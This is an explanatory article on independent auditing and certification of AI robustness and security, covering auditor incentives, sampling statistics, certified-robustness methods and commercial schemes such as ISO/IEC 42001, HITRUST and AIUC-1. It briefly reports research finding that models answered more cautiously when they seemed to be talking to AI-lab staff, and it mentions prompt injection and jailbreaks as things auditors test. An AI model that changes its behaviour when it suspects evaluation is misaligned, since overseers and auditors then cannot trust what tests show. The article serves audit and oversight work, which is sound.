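# Third-party audits and certification of AI robustness and security, and their effect on developers' compliance

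## What an independent AI auditor does and why it might change a developer's conduct

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination by an organization that neither built the system nor plans to buy it. The auditor gathers evidence about the system or its developer and judges it against stated criteria. Developers' promises about robustness and security matter most here. Robustness means that the system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change, whether by accident or through an attack. Security means that the developer protects the model, the data and the surrounding systems against theft, tampering and misuse. Accountants and product-testing laboratories have long done comparable work in other industries, but AI auditing is much younger, and people in the field still disagree about what a rigorous audit must contain.

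### Why outsiders cannot check for themselves

Suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its customers, and the vendor says the chatbot resists attempts to trick it into revealing account details. The bank can try a few tricks itself, but it cannot see how many the vendor tried, how many worked, or which results the vendor left out of the sales material. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with the most capable models, for which public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. Publishing everything would not solve this problem, because some details would help attackers and others mean little without an expert to interpret them.

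The developer gains from the claim whether or not it is true. The people who decide whether a model is safe to release are employed by a company that is also competing for market position and more capable models, and Brundage and colleagues point to internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. The market can make this worse through adverse selection. A careless developer can spend less on safety than a careful one and still make a similar claim, and buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay the careful one more.

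In March 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, made the case for outside checks in *Independent Evaluations*. NTIA acknowledged that self-assessment had advantages, since a company's own staff have access to the relevant material and internal methods were then more mature than external ones. It also accepted that pressure to open internal reviews to the public might make them less thorough. But it thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, because companies may be more lenient with themselves than an outsider would be, and because other fields had found independent checks necessary. Its list of what an audit should check begins with whether the system suits its actual use, and whether its processes, controls and performance are as claimed.

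### Who does the checking, and what the check is called

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. In *Conformity Assessment Basics*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sorts these assessments by who carries them out. The first party is generally the maker, the second party is generally the buyer, and a third party is an independent body with no interest in the deal between them. Governments have a separate role where the law sets requirements.

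*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) uses an electric coffee pot to make a point about standards, and the same example can illustrate the remaining terms. If the maker tests its own pot and declares it safe, that is first-party assessment, and the statement is a supplier's declaration of conformity. A hotel chain that tries the pot before ordering a thousand is doing second-party assessment, and an outside laboratory that tests it is doing third-party assessment.

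Suppose the laboratory measures how hot the handle gets after an hour. That is an evaluation, which Brundage and colleagues define as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or the organisation running it. The result is a temperature, without a judgement of whether it is acceptable. If the maker has claimed that the handle stays below 50 degrees, checking that claim is verification. In an audit, which is more systematic, the auditor examines the maker's records, compares the findings with the requirements, and reports how far the maker meets them. An independent body may then certify the pot by formally stating that it meets a named standard. The certifier may later take pots from shops and retest them, which is called surveillance. The certifier can itself be accredited, which means that an authority has examined it and recognised it as competent and impartial.

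A certificate can cover an organisation's management system without covering its products. For ISO 27001, a common information-security standard, the certifier looks at how an organisation manages security. A well-managed organisation can still produce a badly designed product, so it matters which of the two a certificate covers.

Writers on AI use these terms inconsistently. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, uses "third-party AI assessment" for all of these activities, while *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes assurance from audit. A company that advertises an "independent evaluation" may mean only that someone outside the company measured something.

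Carnahan and Phelps say that a supplier's own declaration is generally enough for products whose failure would do little harm, or in markets with suitable penalties and ways of removing bad products. The most capable AI models are not low-harm products, so the case for self-declaration depends on penalties and recalls.

### Robustness, resilience and security

The criteria have to come from somewhere, and a common starting point is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST is now revising. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the relevant chapter, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

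- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- outputs that people can explain and interpret
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

NIST places robustness under validity and reliability. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance across varied circumstances, and adds that a system in an unexpected setting should also limit harm to people. Resilience is the ability to withstand an unexpected adverse event, to degrade safely where necessary, and to return to normal function. Security includes resilience but also covers avoiding, resisting and responding to attacks. A secure system keeps its information confidential, intact and available by preventing unauthorised access and use. The threats NIST names include adversarial examples (inputs altered so that the model errs), poisoned training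 data, and the extraction of a model through its public interface.

The bank's chatbot could be robust, resilient or secure without being all three. It is robust if it handles misspelled and hostile questions without giving away account details. It is resilient if, when its database fails, it passes customers to a human and later recovers. It is secure if, among other things, an intruder cannot copy the model or plant text in its training data. A vendor could fully protect the model from intruders and still sell a chatbot that follows a customer's malicious instructions.

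NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement, so an auditor cannot pass or fail a system using only NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Someone first has to write a claim that specifies the system, the behaviour, the conditions and the pass mark.

### How an audit could change what a developer does

Most obviously, an audit can change a developer's conduct through the law, which can require an audit, keep unaudited products off the market, or punish what the auditor finds. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) observes that assessment against a defined standard can be especially effective in prompting action, such as compulsory repairs. But an audit rarely does this alone. American rules for children's products require independent testing, and Carnahan and Phelps note that the regulator combines it with civil and criminal penalties, surveillance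 of imports and shops, and recalls. For the legal route to work, the requirement must be specific enough for a breach to be identifiable, the result must reach an authority able to act, and the penalty must outweigh the savings from ignoring the rule. Brundage and colleagues find few substantive standards in existing AI regulation, which mostly obliges companies to have some safety and security policy. Under such rules, an auditor can confirm that a company follows its own policy even if that policy requires little.

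Customers can also put pressure on developers. Companies will volunteer and pay for certification if people avoid products without it, as independent testing organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories show. This requires buyers who can see and understand the result, care about it, and can find another supplier. It probably works best with large companies and government agencies, whose procurement departments can read audit reports. It has little effect on a developer with few customers, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of Safe Superintelligence Inc., which does not prioritise selling to enterprises. The pressure grows as more vendors publish audits, because a missing report then looks suspicious and a vendor can no longer withhold a bad result without drawing attention.

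Insurers and investors could in theory put more pressure on developers than customers can. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that American building owners follow fire codes largely because they cannot get fire insurance otherwise. With AI, insurers have so far sought to avoid coverage instead. State commissioners had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 report in The Information that CSIS cites. CSIS puts much of the blame on insurers' inability to check whether clients have the risk controls they claim.

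A blanket exclusion gives a company no reason to improve, because no improvement would restore its cover. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, urges insurers to offer cover in return for good risk management instead. A few have begun to do so. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself, though such specialist products are limited to $25–50 million per client. This approach works only if terms vary with audit results and the developer needs the cover. The largest developers may not need it. CSIS reports that OpenAI has only about $300 million of cover and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet. Insurers may have more influence over the businesses that deploy these models, and those businesses could demand audited ones. Similarly,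 investors will respond to an audit only if they expect safety failures to cost them money.

Another route to changing a developer's conduct is discovery, in which the auditor finds a fault the developer had missed and the developer fixes it without any threat of punishment. Brundage and colleagues recount that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, found problems before some releases that developers then repaired. The auditor needs enough skill and access to see what the company's own staff did not, and must report the fault before fixing it would mean a delay the developer won't accept. The developers in these cases took part voluntarily, so the cases are good evidence that outsiders find faults but weaker evidence of what a reluctant company would do about them. Because discovery depends on the developer wanting to know about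 its faults, the other routes are needed for developers that would rather not.

### How audits fail

An auditor may depend on the company it audits. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes many assessors as small organisations, vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies they evaluate. Banning fees tied to the result does not solve this, because the auditor may still hope for another contract or continued access. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of the firm's fees, and AI auditors would find it hard to stay below that share with only a handful of frontier developers to audit. A field experiment with pollution auditors directly tested how much payment matters. Independence also depends on who controls the engagement. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association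 of leading developers, says developers may bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This makes engineering sense, but it lets the company under examination decide when and how deeply it is assessed.

An auditor's dependence on a developer can also be social. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards, quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

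Shallow access is a more ordinary problem. At the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access: they could query the model and read its answers, but not see its internal workings. Such access can be enough to find a fault, but it is a poor basis for saying that no serious fault exists, and it reveals almost nothing about how well the company guards its servers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that firms may withhold information for commercial reasons or because they fear that oversharing will weaken their security. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a million documents can be as useless as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Even good access can yield misleading evidence. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory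 Transluce reported that models changed their behaviour according to whom they appeared to be talking to. The average effect was small, but models tended to answer apparent AI-lab employees more cautiously.

An honest auditor with full access can still miss a serious risk if the audit criterion is weak. Carnahan and Phelps imagine a safety standard for a coffee pot that covers the cord but ignores the heating element. The certificate would be accurate, and the pot could still start a fire. The Center for Democracy and Technology sees a similar problem in New York City's audit law for hiring tools, whose scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. Tightening the criterion can also backfire, because a rigid checklist can lead companies to satisfy the list and neglect the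 risk, while a loose one lets them shop for a lenient auditor.

A bad audit result sometimes has no consequences, as the contract may keep the report secret or nobody with authority may read it. Amodei's proposal would let evaluators publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

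An AI system, unlike a coffee pot, may change a good deal after it is tested. Developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them, and users find new uses for both, so an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to state the conditions it rests on and to expire when they no longer hold. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a new audit.

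### Four questions to ask of any audit

Most of these strengths and weaknesses come to light under four questions, which apply as well to a statute as to a commercial certificate or a voluntary promise:

1. Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?
2. What evidence does the auditor see?
3. Against what criterion does the auditor judge it?
4. What follows from a bad result?

The age of the evidence is part of the second question, because an auditor who examined the March version of a model cannot vouch for the version on sale in June.

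## How a claim of robustness is audited, step by step

Suppose a company sells a camera system that reads speed-limit signs for cars, and its brochure describes the image classifier as "robust to bad weather and tampering". An auditor cannot check that description because it doesn't specify the software version, the density of fog or how many misread signs would make it false. Before any testing, someone has to rewrite it to specify the system, behaviour, conditions and pass mark. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a robustness claim. The evidence for or against the claim includes test results, logs, documents and records of how the company built the system.

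### Turning the brochure into a claim

The company first has to set the system boundary, which means deciding whether its claim covers the classifier alone or the whole chain of camera, cropping software and classifier. A classifier can read cropped photographs perfectly while the cropping software misses half the signs in heavy rain, which is why Owotogbe and colleagues warn against treating evidence about a model as evidence about the product that contains it. Suppose the company chooses the whole chain, with version 4.2 of the classifier.

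Next it sets the conditions, for example German public roads in daylight, rain, and fog down to 100 metres of visibility. Robustness to one kind of change is no evidence of robustness to another, so the claim excludes snow unless the company adds it and the auditor tests it. The auditor should list such exclusions openly, since most drivers would assume "bad weather" includes snow.

A claim about tampering needs a threat model, a set of assumptions about what an attacker knows and can do. The company might assume an attacker who has a copy of the classifier and can slightly alter the digital image on its way from the camera. Someone who puts a sticker on the sign has different abilities, and a defence against one attacker may be useless against the other.

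Finally, the claim needs a metric, here the share of signs the system misreads, and a pass criterion, here a limit on that share. The law rarely sets the limit. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of robustness. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, argue that the limit should come from a risk analysis, so that the number of misread signs tolerated depends on the harm a misread sign can do. Doms works for the certification company TÜV AUSTRIA.

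The brochure's sentence has now become two claims. The first is that version 4.2, with its standard camera, misreads at most 1 percent of speed-limit signs under the listed conditions. The second is that, for at least a stated share of signs, altering the digital image by less than a stated amount does not change the reading. The auditor will need different methods to check the two claims.

### What the auditor can see

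Owotogbe and colleagues describe three types of access. Black-box access, in which the auditor sees only the system's answers, is enough to count misread signs. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its intermediate computations. An auditor with the weights can find weak spots much faster by calculating which small changes to an image change the answer most. Outside-the-box access covers the material around the model, such as code, documentation, data and the company's own test results.

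A company can grant one type of access without the others, and the right mix depends on the claim. For the weather claim, the auditor could do without the weights but would badly want the training data and internal test records, to check that the company had not trained the classifier on the test photographs. For the tampering claim, the weights matter a great deal because the attacker has them under the threat model. An auditor without them would be testing against a weaker attacker than the one in the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues want an audit policy to state what the auditor could not inspect and how this limits the conclusion.

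### How many clean trials are enough

Exhaustive testing is infeasible because the range of possible inputs is too large, according to *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the TÜV association of inspection companies and the Fraunhofer research institute HHI. The auditor therefore has to test a sample of inputs, and the value of the result depends on how the auditor draws that sample.

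Nessler and colleagues ask for a description of the application domain precise enough that someone could, in theory, collect random examples from it one at a time. For the sign reader, this might mean picking German roads and times of day at random, driving there and photographing the first speed-limit sign. The auditor should collect the sample after training ends, and the developers must not learn anything about it beforehand. A fixed test set for every certificate applicant would soon fail this condition, because developers would learn what was in it and build their training data to match.

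Suppose the auditor draws *n* signs in this way and the system reads every one correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. To support a limit of 1 percent, the auditor needs *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1, or 299 clean trials. A limit of 0.1 percent needs 2,995. To allow one misread sign and still support the 1 percent limit, the auditor must plan for 473 trials from the start.

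Even a system that is better than the company claims can often fail this test. One that misreads one sign in 200, half the error rate the company claims, gets through 299 trials without a mistake only about 22 percent of the time. One that misreads one sign in 1,000 still fails about a quarter of the time. An honest company therefore has a reason to pay for a larger sample with a few permitted errors, and a less honest one has a reason to repeat the test until it passes. If a system misreads exactly 1 percent of signs and the company commissions 20 separate tests of 299 signs, the probability that at least one test has no errors is about 64 percent, and the company could publish only that one. An auditor who sees only the final test cannot correct for this, which is a good argument for giving auditors access to the internal records.

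The trials also have to be independent. If the auditor uses 299 consecutive video frames of one sign in a drizzle, that is closer to a single trial. A clean overall result can also hide a high failure rate in one condition. If one sign in 50 in the sample stands in fog, the 299 trials include about six foggy ones, and six clean trials are compatible with a failure rate in fog as high as 39 percent. To claim that the limit holds in fog specifically, the auditor needs 299 signs in fog.

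### Why this arithmetic fails against an attacker

Random tests measure how often failures occur by chance, but an attacker searches for them. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on provably robust networks, points out that the small changes behind adversarial examples are easy to compute but rare in ordinary use. Suppose that one in a million slightly altered images makes the sign reader fail. An auditor who tests 299 random alterations has about a 0.03 percent chance of finding one. An attacker who computes one can reuse it, with a failure rate close to 100 percent.

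The attacker also learns from each attempt and uses the result to choose the next one, so the trials are neither random nor independent. Attackers who study a new defence after its publication adapt in the same way. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, recount that many defences looked effective until stronger attacks broke them. In their view, the most anyone can say for such a defence is that a specific attack failed to break it.

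An auditor can disprove a claim that no successful attack exists within the threat model by finding one. A failed attack proves much less, but it is still useful evidence if the auditor reports how hard the testers tried, including what they knew about the model, which methods they used, and how much time and computing power they had. Failing to break a system after a month with the model's weights is stronger evidence of robustness than failing after an afternoon of black-box queries.

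### Two meanings of "certificate"

Failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists, so some researchers try to prove that no attack of a given size can succeed. They call the result a certificate, which is easily confused with the kind issued by a certification body, whose value depends on the body's competence and independence. A mathematical certificate is a proven statement about one model's answer to one input. Anyone with the model can recalculate it, so it matters much less who paid for it. But it covers only what the theorem states, and the developer may well have produced it without any outside check.

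Randomized smoothing is a widely used way to obtain such a proof. The computer takes a photograph, makes many copies, adds random noise to each, and lets the original classifier label them all. The most common label becomes the answer. This voting procedure is a new classifier, the smoothed classifier, and it is the one that the guarantee covers. Cohen and colleagues proved that its answer cannot change as long as the change to the photograph is smaller than the radius

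*R* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*A is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and *p*B is the probability that it receives the runner-up label. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For *p*A = 0.9 and *p*B = 0.1, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, so with σ = 0.5, *R* = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula is easiest to understand with only two labels. When an attacker shifts the photograph, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. In the worst case, a straight boundary separates the two labels and the attacker moves the cloud directly towards it. A winning share of 90 percent means that the centre of the cloud lies 1.28 standard deviations from that boundary. One standard deviation is 0.5 here, so the attacker has to move the photograph by 0.64 before the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues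 showed that any other boundary is at least as favourable to the defender, and that nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

The auditor cannot know *p*A exactly and estimates it by counting votes. Unlike in the search for attacks, these trials are random, because the computer draws the noise and the attacker cannot influence it. The earlier arithmetic therefore applies again. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that *p*A is at least 0.997, which gives a radius of about 1.37. The guarantee always carries this small chance of error. The car would also have to run the classifier many times for every sign. If the company ships the original classifier to save computing time, the certificate does not apply to the product.

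### What the radius leaves out

A radius of 0.64 is small. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which are scaled from 0 to 1. Changing 1,000 values by about 5 of the usual 255 brightness levels each would reach this limit. A sticker that changed 1,000 values by 100 levels each would produce a distance of about 12, far beyond the guarantee. Tilting the sign can also change many pixels at once, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that standard certificates are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. The guarantee also doesn't cover poisoned training data or theft of the model.

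Even within the radius, the proof shows only that the answer is stable. If the classifier reads a 30 sign as an 80, the certificate guarantees that it will also read every image within the radius as an 80. Cullen and colleagues add that an image may already contain an attack when it reaches the classifier, and can then receive a valid certificate for the wrong answer. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label for every input, which would always earn a certificate but be useless. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model labels correctly and provably keeps labelling correctly within the radius. This figure depends on the choice of test images, so the auditor again needs a proper random sample.

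Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security", partly because a company that believes its model is certified may neglect other protections. Some would reply that partial protection is better than none, but they answer that the word "guarantee" misleads people about how partial the protection is. They also argue that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search for an attack. That danger seems manageable, since a company can keep each image's radius private. The concern about wording is harder to dismiss, but an auditor can address it by always printing the radius, the kind of change and the certified accuracy beside the word "certified".

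### How far the proofs reach now

In a 2022 white paper, Berghoff and colleagues scored how ready different aspects of AI systems were for certification, on a scale from 0 to 10. Traceability and risk management, where auditors could adapt familiar methods, scored highest. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most further work. The researchers described the scores as rough estimates based on their own experience. They also thought breakthroughs allowing full auditability were unlikely in the near future, and that prediction has held up reasonably well for robustness.

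One way to certify robustness is to limit a network's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output scores can change per unit of change in the input. If the constant is 1 and the winning score leads the next by 1.0, no change to the input smaller than 1/√2, or about 0.71, can change the answer. This certificate requires only a single run of the model, with no voting or sampling error. Until recently, most networks certified this way had at most 32 million parameters. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained versions with one and two billion and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The larger model reached a certified accuracy of 41.2 percent at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1 reached 22.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier Lipschitz model.

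Those results advance the method, but they fall far short of what a buyer would call a guarantee. At a radius of 1, the model gave a wrong or unprotected answer for more than three quarters of the photographs, and its ordinary accuracy was only 41.0 percent. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37 percent at that radius in 2019 with smoothing, though their guarantee was probabilistic. Results are better on easier tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, Hu and colleagues certified 81.7 percent at a radius of 36/255 with the help of synthetic training images. Reading signs is also a fairly simple task, so the company's figures might be closer to these, but it would have to demonstrate that.

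Another method is formal verification, in which a program translates the network and the permitted changes into a system of constraints, then searches for a proof that no permitted change alters the network's answer. Brau and colleagues explain that a complete search of this kind is NP-complete for common types of network, so the computation required can grow very rapidly with the size of the network. Many tools use faster approximations, which sometimes return "unknown" for a robust network.

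These tools can at least be compared on common benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers of the following year's contest again used standard file formats and ran every tool themselves on standard hardware, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Auditors could adopt this arrangement, in which someone other than a tool's developers tests it.

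### The opinion and its expiry

For the sign reader, a careful auditor might write that the system read 299 randomly chosen signs without error, which supports the claim that version 4.2 misreads at most 1 percent of signs under the listed conditions. The auditor would reach no conclusion about snow, stickers or other cameras. For the tampering claim, the auditor would report the certified accuracy at the stated radius if the product uses a certifiable classifier, and otherwise describe the attacks the testers tried. If the company withheld its training data, the auditor would add that poisoning was not examined. Under some proposals, the opinion would also include an assurance level, a grade for how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

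The opinion should also list the events that would reopen it. Owotogbe and colleagues call for reassessment at planned intervals and after important changes, such as retraining, a new deployment setting or a newly discovered kind of attack. One practitioner in their survey cautioned against repeating the audit after every minor update. For the sign reader, a new camera lens or a launch in France should probably trigger fresh tests, while a redesigned settings menu should not. Agreeing on this list before the audit helps, because neither side yet knows which events it will later want to count.

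### How much support this procedure has

Much of the procedure above follows requirements that Owotogbe and colleagues drew from the research literature. They screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit. They then invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement, and received 128 usable responses. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.20 percent expressed agreement or strong agreement. Comments from two respondents led to a 44th requirement, about models, data and services from outside suppliers, which nobody rated because the survey had already closed.

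Agreement was lowest, at 71.88 percent, for deciding which stakeholders to involve according to risk. Independent review, though central to outside auditing, did only a little better, with 75.78 percent agreeing and about a fifth of respondents neutral. The requirement is demanding because the audit would have to disclose who selected and funds the auditor, and whether the auditor had earlier helped to build the system.

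The survey is weak evidence that the requirements work. About 81 percent of respondents had three years or less of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and only 42 of the 128 listed this work among their activities. People who liked the idea may also have been more likely to reply. Many of the requirements are hard to oppose, such as checking data quality, which 87.50 percent endorsed. The accounting firm Deloitte helped fund the research, though the authors state that it had no role in the design or analysis.

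Nobody has yet tried the requirements in a real audit. The survey therefore cannot show that auditors who follow them find more faults, that developers fix more of those faults, or that two auditors examining the same system would reach similar conclusions. Owotogbe and colleagues propose testing whether auditors agree by giving several of them the same system and comparing their scopes, tests and findings.

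### Why language models and agents are harder

Almost every step is harder when the system produces text. Two photographs separated by a small distance usually look alike, but distance between texts is a poor guide to meaning. Adding "not" can reverse an instruction, while rewording it completely may leave its meaning unchanged. A proof covering all texts within a few edits of the original would therefore include some requests that should get a different answer and leave out most of the rewordings an attacker might try.

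Robustness is also harder to certify mathematically for language models. They rely on a component called attention, which uses parts of the input to decide how much weight to give other parts. Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so auditors can't use the single-run certificate without changing the architecture. To their knowledge, no one has certified a transformer, the type of network built around attention, at radii comparable to those of older image networks.

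The auditor also has to define what counts as a pass. This is harder for a chatbot than for a system that reads signs, because a chatbot can give many acceptable answers to the same question, so the auditor can't just check whether its answer stays the same. A person or another model has to judge each reply, and the judge's mistakes become part of the measured failure rate.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as browsers and email, make the counting harder still. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of a serious error at each step and the errors are independent, a task of 50 steps has about a 39 percent chance of at least one. In practice the steps depend on each other, so an auditor cannot test them separately and multiply the results. An agent also reads web pages and messages written by strangers, so hostile input can arrive during ordinary use. It may also depend on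 a model that another company can change without notice. For systems built on language models, Owotogbe and colleagues suggest that auditors look at jailbreaks (prompts that lead a model to break its rules), the model's interactions with its tools, and evidence about its outside dependencies.

An auditor could still test a narrow claim, such as that a shopping agent never pays out more than $100 without a person's approval. The best evidence for that claim might come mostly from the payment software rather than the model, because a few lines of ordinary code can block the transaction whatever the agent decides, and auditors have known how to check that kind of software for decades.

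## Certificates that companies buy: ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2, HITRUST and AIUC-1

A bank that buys a chatbot is more likely to receive a standard certificate from the vendor than an audit of one precisely worded claim. The vendor picks a scheme, pays an auditor, and sends the same document to every customer who asks. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work, SOC 2 covers the security controls around a service, and HITRUST's AI security certification covers the controls around a deployed AI system. AIUC-1 adds test attacks on an AI agent.

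### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its auditors

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard that lists what an organisation's AI management system must contain. Such a system is the set of policies, roles and routines through which the organisation assesses the risks of its AI, assigns responsibility for them and follows up when something goes wrong. ISO and IEC publish the standard, but independent certification bodies audit organisations against it and issue the certificates. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit, in which the auditor first reviews the system's documents and design, then checks whether it works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, and the certifier does a surveillance audit each year.

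The auditor might ask who approved the release of the bank's chatbot, which risks the vendor had listed beforehand, and what happened after the last complaint. A vendor could have all of this in order and still have a chatbot that gives away account details to a persistent stranger. The bank does learn from the certificate that someone at the vendor is responsible for such failures, which helps when one occurs.

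The value of a certificate depends heavily on whether the certifier understands AI. A firm that has long certified quality or information-security management might employ nobody who knows how an attacker poisons training data. In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers that adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general requirements for bodies that certify management systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links the standard's specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff to the newness of the market.

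A national accreditation body can then examine the certifier. The audit firm Schellman, for example, says it was the first that ANAB, an American accreditation body, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation does more to address certifiers' competence than their financial conflict of interest, since the company under audit still chooses and pays the certifier.

### Security controls: SOC 2 and HITRUST

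SOC 2 is strictly an attestation, not a certification. An accounting firm examines a service provider's controls under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report describes the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers how they worked over a period. In the December 2024 Type 2 examination of FAIR Health, an American organisation that handles health data, the auditors tested samples for about 200 control requirements over the previous 12 months. A SOC 2 report has no formal expiry date, but it describes a past period, so customers usually want a new one each year.

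The company has considerable freedom in choosing which controls to put forward. HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026) argues that this flexibility lets companies do the minimum needed for a report. HITRUST sells a competing product, but the objection is reasonable. A buyer can act on it by reading the list of controls as well as the auditor's opinion.

HITRUST, founded in 2007 to help American healthcare companies with security rules, prescribes the controls itself. Its entry-level assessment, e1, has 43 requirements and the middle one, i1, has 182; both lead to one-year certificates. The most demanding, r2, averaged 387 requirements in 2025 and leads to a two-year certificate with a check halfway through. The AI security certification adds as many as 44 requirements to any of these, and HITRUST also offers it on its own.

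The company hires an assessor from a list of firms that HITRUST has authorised, but HITRUST reviews every assessment and issues the certificate. With SOC 2, the accounting firm that does the examination also issues the report. In 2025, HITRUST returned 14.2 percent of submissions to the assessor for more work. Of the queries its reviewers raised, 16 percent concerned requirements that assessors had marked as not applicable, which is an easy way to avoid a difficult requirement. HITRUST's review does not remove commercial pressure altogether, because HITRUST also earns its money from the companies it certifies.

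A company can earn a HITRUST certificate with some requirements only partly met. It then receives a corrective action plan for each important gap, and 65 percent of r2 assessments in 2025 included at least one such plan. The bank should ask to see these plans, since they may concern the control it cares about.

According to HITRUST's assessment documentation, its AI certification covers only security, not safety, fairness or how a company's own employees use AI, and is not a complete check of compliance with the EU AI Act. HITRUST makes a stronger claim in its advertising, that the certification "proves AI systems are secure in practice". But an assessor who confirms that a vendor restricts access to its model has not shown that a skilled attacker would fail to get in.

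### AIUC-1 and its test attacks

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup launched in 2025, wrote AIUC-1 to cover risks that older schemes leave out, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than 50 controls in six areas. An outside auditor gathers the evidence and writes the report. AIUC does the technical testing and repeats it every quarter between the annual audits, a much shorter interval than in the other schemes.

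These audits require more evidence than policy documents. Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to perform them, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent faces thousands of hostile prompts before it can earn a certificate. The voice-AI company ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories.

That number is less informative than it looks. Hostile prompts are not random samples, so even a test with no failures would not put an upper limit on the failure rate. To judge the result, a buyer would need to know how the testers chose their attacks, how many succeeded, and what ElevenLabs changed afterwards.

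Scope is also a problem because, as Zeltser points out, AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product, tools and data flows to submit. Documents alone can also satisfy some controls on safety and harm to society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, for instance, lists a requirement to "implement or document" guardrails against misuse for cyberattacks.

AIUC has more roles than a certifier normally has. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business discourages lenient certification, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified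 agents.

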